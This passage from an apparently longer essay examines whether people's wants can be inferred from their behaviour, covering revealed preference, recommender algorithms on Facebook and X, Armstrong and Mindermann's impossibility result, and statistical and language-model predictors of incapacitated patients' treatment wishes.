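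Park and colleagues removed interview passages at random, so their cuts can't separate the effect of facts from the effect of reasons. A more revealing experiment would change only the reasons. Suppose a woman tells an interviewer that she gave up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse, and her simulated twin predicts that she will try cultured meat. The researchers could edit that passage to say that she gave up meat because she had never liked the taste, and keep her age, job, politics and shopping habits the same. A twin that used her reason should now predict that she will refuse. If its prediction stayed the same, it was probably relying on generalizations about people who give up meat.

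## Whether wants can be read off behaviour

The woman in that experiment would have told an interviewer why she gave up meat. Most records of behaviour don't include such explanations, so we have to infer what people want from what they do. The economic doctrine of revealed preference makes this seem easy, because it holds that people's choices show what they prefer or, in its strictest version, that a preference is just a pattern of choices.

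### Preferences as choices

Economists used to explain purchases by utility, the satisfaction people get from goods. Nobody could measure satisfaction, so later economists relied on indifference curves, which join combinations of goods that a consumer likes equally well. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson argued that traces of the old idea remained. Economists had little reason to believe the curves had their usual shape except that it led to plausible predictions of what people would buy, so using the curves to explain those purchases was circular.

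Samuelson wanted a theory of consumers that made no reference to satisfaction and mainly required their choices to be consistent. Suppose a woman spends £12 on four coffees when she could have bought six teas for the same money. If she buys six teas the following week, when she could still afford four coffees, her choices conflict. An economist can check for such conflicts with only her receipts and a list of prices.

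In his Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared this kind of description to physics. It helps physicists make predictions to say that a ball rolls down a slope as if to minimise a certain quantity, although nobody thinks the ball is deliberating. The comparison supports the method in the same way as Friedman's billiard player. But the ball fits the description perfectly without wanting anything, so a person's choices could also look like the pursuit of a goal that she doesn't have.

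Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended the doctrine against economists who hoped to improve their theories with psychology and brain scans. If such evidence suggests a new theory that makes new predictions about choices, economists can test it on choices alone. If the theory makes no new predictions about choices, they argue, the change is empty. They still accept that psychology can be useful to economists, as the blog Noahpinion (2015) points out.

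Treating preferences as nothing more than choices is sensible for someone who only needs to forecast sales. But an economist who does so can't call any consistent pattern of choices a mistake. By this rule, an employee who is in the default pension plan because she never opened the letter about it prefers that plan just as much as one who compared every plan and chose it.

### Manners and beliefs

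The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that choices often reflect something other than what a person most wants. In one example, a dinner guest who would enjoy an apple leaves the last one in the bowl out of politeness, though she would have taken one if there had been two. These choices look inconsistent until we know that she is trying not to take the last apple. Even Samuelson's check on a shopper's receipts may therefore depend on knowing her reasons.

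Hausman (2000) argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that economists should abandon the idea of revealed preference, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose a café has accidentally swapped the labels on its regular and decaffeinated coffee, and a man who is avoiding caffeine buys the cup marked "decaf". Going by what is in the cup, he has revealed a preference for caffeine. To avoid this conclusion, an economist has to mention what the man thought he was buying.

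Hausman found the problem of inferring preferences from choices especially clear in game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what other people do. For example, two friends might both prefer to meet in the café, but one goes to the library because she thinks the other will be there. Her choice doesn't show that she prefers the library. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, add that people can have preferences about things they can't choose, such as which season it is.

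A defender of revealed preference could try to infer people's beliefs from further choices, for instance by inviting the man to bet on whether his cup contains caffeine. But the bet shows what he believes only if we assume he wants to win it. Hausman thought that economists had turned a reasonable demand for testable theories into an unreasonable ban on mentioning mental states. The claim that the man wants to avoid caffeine can be tested by correcting the labels and seeing whether he buys the other cup.

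### The inversion problem

Many recommendation algorithms rely on a version of revealed preference, treating what people click on or buy as what they want. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The manufacturer only wants the owner to enjoy having it. The pantry always reorders the milk, and it introduces her to new foods that she likes.

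The owner also can't resist Doritos when they are in front of her, so she has always kept just a few small bags in the house. The pantry tracks how quickly she finishes these and starts to order large bags, then more of them. She ends up eating far more than she wants to, and would be half glad if someone took the pantry away. Yet its predictions of what she will eat could be excellent throughout.

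Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem because the goal involves a mental state that the data don't record and that must be inferred from behaviour. They compare the task to sonar. A submarine commander can't see outside, but can measure how long a sound takes to echo back. If sound travels at 1,500 metres a second and the round trip takes two seconds, the object is 1,500 metres away. The speed depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity, so the commander needs physics to turn a time into a distance. If the assumed speed is wrong, repeating the measurement won't correct the error.

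The pantry lacks an account of how wants lead to eating, including when people eat things against their own wishes. More data on what the owner eats would improve its forecasts without supplying that account.

The same problem arises when software learns from experts. Developers usually train programs that read X-rays on radiologists' diagnoses, because more direct records of patients' conditions are rarely available. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. The developers want the radiologist's considered judgement, but they test the program on whether it matches the diagnosis he gave. A program that predicted his tired mistakes would score higher than one that found the fractures he had missed. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist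 had been working.

Baseball is a rare case where anyone can see the difference. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires enforce a shorter, wider oval. A robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval. There is no rule book to compare the pantry owner's behaviour with.

### What people click on and what they ask to see

In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues looked for an inversion problem on Facebook by comparing two of its algorithms. News Feed orders posts from a user's friends and learns from the user's quick reactions to them. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from choices that users say they make more carefully. The researchers expected News Feed to favour people of the user's own race more strongly than People You May Know does, because snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones.

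Researchers recorded the first 60 posts shown to each of 662 American users and asked how much the user wanted to see each one. Among posts that users rated equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average. The users' own ratings showed no detectable racial preference. For 436 of these users, the researchers also examined 60 friend suggestions and detected no bias. An audit of 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, had similar results, though the estimate for friend suggestions was less precise.

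A difference of 1.19 places out of 60 is small, but it put the least wanted quarter of posts by people of the user's own race about level with the second least wanted quarter of posts by other people. For 104 of the American users, the researchers also had a record of recent reactions and comments. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. An algorithm that used those reactions to infer what users want would overestimate their preference for their own group.

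It is less clear that haste explains the difference between the two algorithms. For friend suggestions, Agan and colleagues asked users how familiar the person was, not how much they wanted to add them, so they compared the two algorithms with different kinds of answer. This also weakens their reply to the worry that users hid their prejudices. They argued that users would have had the same motive to hide them for both algorithms, but it is easier to admit that someone is unfamiliar than that you don't want to hear from them. Their better evidence against this worry is that none of the 50 users they asked guessed the study was about race.

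The researchers tested haste directly in an experiment with 981 people, who chose films that strangers had apparently recommended. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested their race and gender. People under time pressure were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone like themselves, compared with 1.4 points for people with plenty of time. But in a second experiment, with 753 white men, the figures were 0.5 points under time pressure and 0.8 points with plenty of time, and neither was statistically significant. It is plausible that hurried choices are a worse guide to what people want, but these experiments support this only weakly.

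Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared engagement with users' stated wishes on Twitter, now X. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. In February 2023 the researchers collected the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, they asked the user whether they wanted to see others like it.

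Users liked the tweets Twitter's ranking chose slightly better overall than those in a chronological list, by 0.06 standard deviations, so their behaviour did contain some information about what they wanted. But the political tweets it chose were much angrier than those in the chronological list, and users liked them less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, so someone who relied on revealed preference would have concluded that it served users better.

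When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, the selection became less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Stated wishes thus favoured the user's own side more, whereas Agan and colleagues had found that they favoured the user's own group less than Facebook's ranking did. What people want on reflection isn't necessarily more open-minded than what they click on. However, Milli and colleagues could choose from only about 20 tweets per user, and users might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more of them.

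### The poker player

The researchers in these studies assumed that users' statements reflected what they wanted better than their clicks did. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

Suppose a man plays online poker every night and loses. He may enjoy the game and regard the losses as the price of an evening's entertainment. He may hate it and be choosing badly, or he may have no preference and sit down at the computer in the way that a ball rolls down a slope. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how much he wants each thing he could do, and a planner p, which turns those scores into actions. The planner includes all his good sense, mistakes and biases. Together they produce his policy π, which is what he does in every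 possible situation:

π = p(R)

If his only options are to play or go to bed, the three readings look like this:

| Reading | Score for playing | Score for bed | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He enjoys it | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score | Plays |
| He hates it and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score | Plays |
| He has no preference | 0 | 0 | Plays, whatever the scores | Plays |

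Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's whole policy and can therefore predict them perfectly. Even then, the person's behaviour places no limit on what they might want. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, because there is always a planner (a way of turning wants into actions) that produces that behaviour whatever the wants are.

Watching the man in new situations reveals what he wants only if we assume that he chooses what he wants. We made that assumption about both groups when we used the arrival of cultured meat to distinguish the diners who cared about animals from those who disliked the taste. A man who wants the opposite of everything he appears to want, and always picks what he wants least, would behave exactly like an ordinary person in every situation. Nobody believes that such people exist, but we can't rule them out by observing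 behaviour.

We can't rule out the false readings by choosing the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a set of wants. Suppose we had a program for the poker player's real wants and biases. We could turn it into the opposite reading by adding two minus signs, one to the wants and one to the planner. We could also run the program to find out what he does, then add a line specifying that he does this whatever he wants. Both new programs would be hardly any longer than the original.

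Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the false readings are simpler than the true one, because a realistic account would have to include many facts that the behaviour leaves open, such as how far each bias distorts each choice. They call this part a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true account is very short.

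A follower of Dennett might object to the reading with no preference. If the shortest way to predict the man is to calculate what he wants and then what he will do about it, his wants are in the program, whatever label someone adds at the end. This is a good reply to that reading, but it doesn't rule out the one with the minus signs. The program with opposite wants performs almost the same calculation, so we need something other than its predictions to decide which scores count as wanting and which as dreading.

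This matters to anyone who has to act on the man's behalf, such as by deciding whether to block the poker site. If they can assume nothing about how well he chooses, any decision they make could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake, depending on what he wants.

### What an assumption can buy

People judge one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make. Gordon argues that we start to understand other people by supposing that they want what we would want, which may be where some of these assumptions come from.

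One way to infer what people want from their choices is to assume they make a particular error. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, imagine a woman who has seen a coin land heads six times in a row. She chooses to receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, she chooses the reverse. If she believes the other side is now "due" (the gambler's fallacy), she has attached blueberries to the result she thinks more likely, so she must prefer them.

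A wrong assumption about her error leads to a wrong conclusion about her wants. If she believes that streaks tend to continue, the same choices show that she prefers huckleberries. If she simply likes betting on a change, they are no evidence of which fruit she prefers.

A similar difficulty affects models of temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone who would take $5 today over $10 tomorrow, but would rather have $10 next Sunday than $5 the day before. The economist David Laibson's model explains this by multiplying the value of everything later than today by a number β. If β is 0.4, tomorrow's $10 is worth only $4 today, so she takes the $5. Next weekend's sums are both in the future, so both are multiplied by β, to $2 and $4, and she prefers the larger one. Economists can estimate β from such choices, but the choices don't show that her impatience is a mistake. An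 economist who removes β to find out what she "really" wants has chosen to treat her more patient choices as her true preferences.

#### Inverse planning

Inverse planning models infer from a person's actions the beliefs and wants that would have led a planner to take them. Many assume that people usually choose what is best for them but make random mistakes. The probability of each action then follows the formula that McFadden used for travellers, with scores for how much the person wants each option. If playing poker scores 1 and going to bed scores 0, the man plays on 73% of nights, but if playing scores −1, he plays on 27%.

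Suppose the model starts with equal probabilities that he enjoys poker and that he hates it. One night of poker makes enjoyment 2.7 times as likely as hatred (0.73 ÷ 0.27). After seven nights, the odds are about 1,100 to 1. If he hates the game but can't resist it late at night, the model now gives a false conclusion a probability close to 1, and each further night raises it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that models like this fail when people make the same mistake repeatedly.

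Evans and colleagues' solution was to let the model infer a person's biases and preferences together. For the poker player, we could add the possibility that he hates the game but gives in to it on 73% of nights. This predicts his evenings as well as enjoyment does, so they no longer show whether he likes poker. But suppose the site offers at breakfast to lock him out for a month, and he accepts. That is evidence that he hates the game, if we assume that he chooses better at breakfast than at midnight. Most people would probably accept this assumption, although someone might reply that he loves poker and feels guilty in the mornings.

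#### Asking people

Asking the man whether he enjoys poker would be easier. But Armstrong and Mindermann count his answer as more behaviour, and treating it as sincere and accurate as another assumption. That assumption is reasonable in many cases, despite the evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. Economists have traditionally trusted what people say less than what they choose, because what people say may not predict what they do and may depend on what they think the questioner wants to hear.

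Surveys are also expensive, but a platform doesn't have to ask everyone about everything. Agan and colleagues suggest surveying a small group of users to find out which kinds of posts people click on more than they say they want to, then correcting the ranking for all users. Kleinberg and colleagues describe how a pantry might learn that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mostly don't mind. Such a rule would be wrong about some 50-year-olds and would need updating if people's feelings about Doritos changed.

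An alternative is to look for behaviour that is harder to do on impulse. In an earlier version of their paper, Milli and colleagues mention a method that judges recommendations by whether they bring people back to the platform later, on the theory that people return to what they value. This could distinguish a good film from a video that someone watched only because it started automatically, but it would fail with the poker player, who comes back every night.

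#### Hurried and deliberate choices

If hurried choices are less reliable, it would help to record how each choice was made. A hospital could note how many hours a radiologist had been working, and a platform could distinguish a pause while scrolling from a comment that took five minutes to write. Agan and colleagues propose comparing such behaviours and using the difference to estimate what people would choose with more thought.

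Kleinberg and colleagues warn that inferring what people would choose with unlimited time from their faster choices means guessing beyond the data. Suppose users favour their own group by six points in their quickest reactions and by four in their slowest. With unlimited time to think, the figure might fall to zero or stay at four. Telling which requires a mathematical theory of how haste affects choice, but psychologists usually say only that haste makes bias worse, not by how much.

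*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about treating deliberate behaviour as a sign of what people want. The researchers asked 715 American X users about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to each user. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own.

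The researchers looked for an explanation in what users did. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to hardly fitted them, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Writing a reply takes more thought than clicking Like, and Kleinberg and colleagues had suggested comments as an example of more deliberate behaviour. According to code the company published in 2023, its algorithm can give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like.

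Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts to argue with them, and that X then shows them similar posts. They haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their evidence on users' own behaviour comes from only 961 actions by 149 people. Few of those actions were replies. A person's values also aren't the same as what she wants to read, since someone who cares about honesty may want to know what liars are saying. But if the explanation is right, a user who replies in agreement and one who replies out of anger both add one to the same count. Working out which of them wanted to see more would require information about why they replied.

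## Predicting treatment choices for patients who cannot speak for themselves

Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient which treatment she would choose or why, and the decision may be whether to keep her alive. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes the case of S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops at home one morning. An ambulance crew resuscitates her, but the lack of oxygen has severely injured her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

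Between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital are unable to decide for themselves when a key decision comes up, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). Some have written an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments they would want. But many people never write one, and directives are often too vague for the situation that arises. A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to decide.

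### Asking the family

In many countries, surrogates are supposed to decide as the patient would have decided, a standard ethicists call substituted judgment. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide this into the factual question of what the patient would choose in these circumstances if she could, and the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, write that most clinical ethicists have asked themselves, "What would they say, if we could talk to them right now?" If nobody knows enough about the patient to answer, surrogates fall back on her best interests, meaning whatever would benefit her most.

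Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would choose. Howard and colleagues report in *AJOB Empirical Bioethics* that, in studies of hypothetical scenarios, surrogates correctly predicted 54% to 68% of the time whether their loved one would accept a treatment, compared with 50% for guessing. Earp and colleagues say that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically preferable. The patient's wishes matter most in these cases, because the choice depends on how she would weigh, for example, a longer life against a more comfortable one.

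These results raise a problem for the view that understanding a person is the way to predict her choices. A husband of many years usually knows a lot about his wife's beliefs, fears and values, but he may not know how she would weigh them against one another in a situation they never discussed. Davidson saw this difficulty in predicting actions from reasons. If Gordon is right that we start by assuming others want what we want, the husband may also be reporting his own preferences. Or people's answers to such questions may be unstable, in which case no predictor could do very well.

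### Predicting from people like the patient

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical tool that would estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. They wanted to ask many people what treatment they would want in various medical situations and find out how the answers varied with characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection. The predictor would use the answers of thousands of people with similar characteristics to estimate whether she would want intensive care.

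As Funer and Hempeler describe the proposal, the survey would also ask about general attitudes, values and personal experiences. The predictor would still rely on correlations, because it would use a person's values the same way it would use her place of birth. Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the prediction. Doctors and relatives could discuss it, follow it unless the surrogate objected, or follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it conflicted with the patient's values.

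Some evidence already suggested that this could work. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, cites a study from 2000 which found that the most common preference predicts elderly patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as their chosen surrogates do.

Most people seem to like the idea of using a predictor. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey of 1,169 people. If an accident left them incapacitated, 78.9% would want doctors and relatives to use a predictor. But the largest group, 54%, just wanted their family to receive the prediction, and only 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected.

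### Statistics about other people

Many people would still feel uneasy about a doctor deciding about S from facts about other women of 26. Sharadin compares this unease to a puzzle about evidence in court. A blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99% of the city's blue buses and another runs the other 1%, but a somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the smaller company. In a civil case, Jane only has to show that her claim is more likely than not, and the figures seem more than enough for that. Yet most American courts would not find against the larger company on the figures alone, even if its share were 99.9%. Legal scholars call such figures naked statistical evidence, and think Jane also needs evidence about the particular bus that hit her car.

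Sharadin then imagines a hospital overriding your advance directive, which nobody has proposed. In the directive, you refused palliative care in exactly the circumstances you are now in. The hospital finds that 99.94% of people like you prefer such care, concludes that you were probably wrong about your own wishes, and gives it to you. Since people are sometimes mistaken about what they want, this could make you more likely to get what you really prefer. Sharadin thinks you would still seem to have a complaint.

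Sharadin considers two explanations. One is that the hospital treats your preference as though your age and education had caused it, which ignores your ability to form preferences for reasons. The other, which he finds more tempting, is that the complaint is an illusion. Suppose a guest brings wine to a host who listens to National Public Radio (NPR), having learned that NPR listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. If he says he chose wine because she listens to NPR, she may be offended, since he seems to imply that she has no better reason for liking it. But he can use the correlation to work out what she would enjoy without thinking that. Sharadin concludes that anyone who is troubled by the use of naked statistics in court should be equally troubled by their use in hospitals.

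The two cases differ in ways that favour the predictor. If courts held companies liable on fleet size alone, the larger company would have to pay for nearly every untraced accident, however carefully its drivers drove. A patient suffers no comparable unfairness when doctors use a statistic to find out what she wants. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler, who defended the predictor against Sharadin and others, add that a court starts by presuming that the defendant isn't liable. Doctors would mostly use the predictor when neither treatment is the default, so there is no such presumption to overturn.

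Sharadin's hospital example is also a poor test of statistical evidence because the hospital overrides a directive. Funer and Hempeler cite Buchanan and Brock, who argued that a directive is an act of choice as well as evidence of a preference. If they are right, you would have much the same complaint about a hospital that overruled you because your sister, who knows you intimately, was certain you had made a mistake. S left no directive, so predicting her wishes from statistics would not overrule any decision of hers.

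### Reasons the patient would endorse

The philosopher Stephen John agrees with Sharadin that using a correlation implies nothing about causes, but he thinks the unease has a different source. He imagines a woman who grew up in a religious family and has decided, after reflection, that its teachings are true. An algorithm that predicts her wishes from her religion uses something she would accept as a reason. John believes it would respect her less if it predicted them equally accurately from her age, which has no place in how she thinks about herself. He also might prefer his son to choose him a birthday present by trying to think as he does, even if Amazon were more likely to get it right. He still counts giving patients the treatment they want as part of respecting them, so he sees a tension rather than a decisive objection.

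Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply that the predictor uses a patient's age or birthplace as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for treating her in a certain way, and isn't meant to reason as she would. In their example, a woman called Tilquin is unconscious after a car accident, and her surrogate, Suarez, must choose her treatment. The predictor has a 55% chance of identifying the treatment she would want, or 75% if he enters her place of birth. But Tilquin wasn't proud of where she was born and didn't want anyone to take it into account. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler accept that Suarez faces a dilemma, but describe it as a conflict between her autonomy, which favours the more accurate prediction, and her separate wish about how others make decisions for her.

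They also imagine a game show in which you win a million dollars if your spouse correctly guesses all your treatment preferences. You would presumably want your spouse to use whatever method worked best. But only a correct answer matters in the game, and John and his critics disagree about whether anything else matters in real treatment decisions. The Tilquin example is more persuasive because it shows a possible drawback of John's principle. In a hundred cases like hers, leaving out the birthplace would give twenty more patients a treatment they wouldn't have chosen.

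The difference between a correlate and a reason can also affect which treatment is right. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, and attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences in what people want. A predictor that used ethnicity would therefore estimate that a Black patient was more likely than a white patient to want resuscitation. But a woman who has avoided these orders because she distrusts hospitals might agree to one with a doctor she has known for years, while a woman who objects to them for religious reasons probably wouldn't.

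The designers of a predictor would have to decide which characteristics to include and how much weight to give each. Sharadin (2019) points out in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* that there may be several reasonable ways to do this. Two well-designed predictors could therefore recommend different treatments for the same patient.

### A model trained on the patient's own records

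Earp and colleagues intended their 2024 proposal to answer the objection that predictors ignore the individual. They would fine-tune a language model on text by or about the patient, such as her emails, blog posts and medical records. If she had agreed while she was well, they could add her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, or a series of choices that showed how she weighed one consideration against another. Developers could also make the model rely more on medical records than on other data, such as shopping history, by training it on the records for more rounds.

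The resulting "digital psychological twin" would predict which treatment S would want, how strong and certain her preference was, and how she would want others to decide for her. It might predict that she would want artificial feeding to continue, even if most women of her age and background would not.

Nobody had built such a system when Earp and colleagues proposed it. They were optimistic partly because of two language models, one fine-tuned on the publications of three of the researchers and the other on Dennett's philosophical writings. The second model's answers to new questions were convincingly similar to Dennett's own. But most people's emails contain very little about treatments such as feeding tubes, whereas a philosopher's publications are full of explicit arguments about the subjects he would be asked about.

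Critics argue that if S wrote in her emails what she would want, her family can simply read them, and if she didn't, the model has little to go on. But a model could still help in some cases, by finding one relevant message among thousands or by adding up many weak clues, as the Facebook models did with Likes. Digital twins had weak results on new questions, which is a reason not to expect too much from clues that have little to do with medical treatment.

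### Whether respect requires knowing why

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, object that even an accurate model would not respect the patient's autonomy. They argue that respecting it requires understanding and applying the personal reasoning behind her preferences, which depends on a rich knowledge of her life and relationships. They point out that a decision could match her preferences by chance. They also argue that only another autonomous person can fully respect someone's autonomy. They add that relatives would find it almost impossible to disregard a tool known for its accuracy, so the model would in effect make the decision.

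A reliable predictor doesn't depend on luck, so the fact that a lucky guess doesn't show respect is no objection to using one. Starke and Jox therefore need their stronger claim that understanding the patient's reasoning matters even when it makes no difference to her treatment. Some patients may feel this way about their families, but others would presumably rather get the right treatment from a stranger than the wrong one from a loving relative.

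Gligorov and Randall's objection is partly about accuracy. As Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, predicting well requires reconstructing a patient's beliefs, desires and fears about medical care, and how these relate to one another. Researchers can test this claim. They have found that assuming a patient shares the most common preference predicts choices as well as surrogates do, which counts against the claim, at least for common decisions.

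Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, denies that respecting autonomy simply means satisfying a patient's treatment preferences. He also questions whether a surrogate who relies on a personalised predictor can meaningfully respect the autonomy of someone who can no longer make decisions. Funer and Hempeler write that Earp and colleagues, in a 2025 commentary, accepted that autonomy involves more than getting what one prefers and described respect for it as a matter of degree. Annoni's doubt about surrogates seems to apply to families as well as to software, because if nobody can respect the autonomy of a person who has lost the capacity to decide, then neither can a husband who understands her reasons.

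Earp and colleagues published a fuller reply to their critics in April 2026. Suppose a grandfather wouldn't want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovering his full cognitive and emotional capacities. They argue that knowing this helps us respect his autonomy, even if we don't understand exactly why he feels that way. They add that relatives predict patients' choices poorly, which suggests that relatives don't often know the patient's reasoning either.

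This is a good argument about the situation Grandpa had in mind, but his reasons could matter if the circumstances were different. Suppose he assumed that his daughter would have to give up her job to nurse him, and a good nursing home has since offered him a free place. If he wanted to refuse treatment to avoid being a burden to her, he might now accept it. If he thought that life without his full faculties wasn't worth living, the offer would make no difference. Someone who knows only that he wanted to refuse treatment before the offer can't tell whether he would still refuse it. Such cases are probably common, since Earp and colleagues themselves say that advance directives often fail to cover the situation a patient ends up in. Knowing Grandpa's reasons would therefore help others predict his choice accurately, which is a different justification from Starke and Jox's view that understanding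 him is part of respecting him.

### When the model gives a reason

A language model can also produce a reason for its prediction. In an example from Earp and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient called John wouldn't want doctors to keep him alive if he couldn't communicate with his family. The reason it produces is based on a 1990 email in which John told Jack how sad he was that Jack's father couldn't communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to live like that himself. Earp and colleagues consider this reason relevant but not decisive, and say people should evaluate it alongside everything else they know about John.

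The email is the evidence here, and the model helps people find it. John's family should first check that the email exists, because language models sometimes invent sources. They would then need to consider what he meant. He may have dreaded being cut off from other people, or he may have been thinking of the strain on Jack's family. If he fell ill in 2026, he would also have had 36 years to change his mind.

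Even a genuine email may not have affected the prediction. The model might have predicted that John would refuse treatment based on what most men his age would do, then cited the email as a plausible justification. Developers could test this by removing the email and any similar messages from his records and retraining the model. If its prediction changed, they would know that the messages had influenced it. They would still need more evidence about John to know whether the messages expressed the reason that would have decided the matter for him.

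A reason without a source, such as "he valued his independence", is much weaker evidence. It is true of so many people that a model could generate it for almost anyone, and relatives might accept it because it sounds familiar. A model could produce a convincing explanation without any information about the individual, as the outsiders did in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments.

*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore's medical school, describes a system that shows which of a person's values drive each recommendation. In an early prototype, participants and the system agreed 86.7% of the time. This is stronger evidence of accurate prediction if participants gave their own answers before seeing its recommendations. The system's explanations need a separate test. For example, if it bases a recommendation on a woman's wish to live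 longer, that recommendation should become less likely when she says she now cares more about comfort.

### Tests against people's own answers

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues built what they call the first proof of concept of a patient preference predictor that uses machine learning. Starke and Jox had called for such a test in a 2024 article, and building the predictor is consistent with their view that predicting a patient's choices accurately isn't enough to respect the patient.

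The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to try to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that hospitals are likely to have in their electronic records, and a third used more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted participants' answers more accurately than the participants' partners did. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%, measured on people whose answers were not in the training data.

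So a model given only demographic facts outperformed the participants' own partners. This is some of the best evidence that correlates are enough for accurate prediction, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Each model was trained on more than 1,400 other people's answers to the same question, while the partners presumably had no such training. The computer that predicted Facebook users' personality scores had a similar advantage over the users' friends.

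How impressive 70.6% accuracy is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 60% did, the best model would be clearly more accurate than predicting that everyone did, but if 70% did, the model would have learned almost nothing that distinguished one person from another. Either way, it would be wrong about roughly three patients in ten. The study trained and tested its models on one question in one country, so it didn't examine how accurate they would be for an unfamiliar treatment or if patients' worries changed.

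A few of a person's earlier decisions can help predict others, though language models don't always use them well. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 samples of people's choices between treatments, and in two experiments it predicted about 70% of their further choices correctly. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten and then levelled off. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that showing language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82.4% of the time, or 76.1% when people could also be undecided.

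The 20 decisions therefore contained useful information that the language models failed to use. This doesn't rule out the personalised predictor that Earp and colleagues propose, which would rely on fine-tuning a model instead of putting examples in its prompt. The decisions were also about other people's treatment, and someone may apply different standards to their own.

All these studies compare predictions with answers to hypothetical questions, because researchers can't check a prediction about a patient like S. She can't tell them whether it is right, and she never will if the feeding stops. Even if she recovered, her illness might have changed what she wanted. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity, by comparing predictions based on their earlier records with what they say shortly before they lose it and, where possible, after they recover.

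People may also be wrong about what they would want. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that if someone's predictions of her own wishes are unreliable, training and testing a model on them is circular. They discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant but later changed her mind and had the operation. At 18 she said she was glad she had. A model that perfectly predicted her refusal would have been wrong about her eventual choice.

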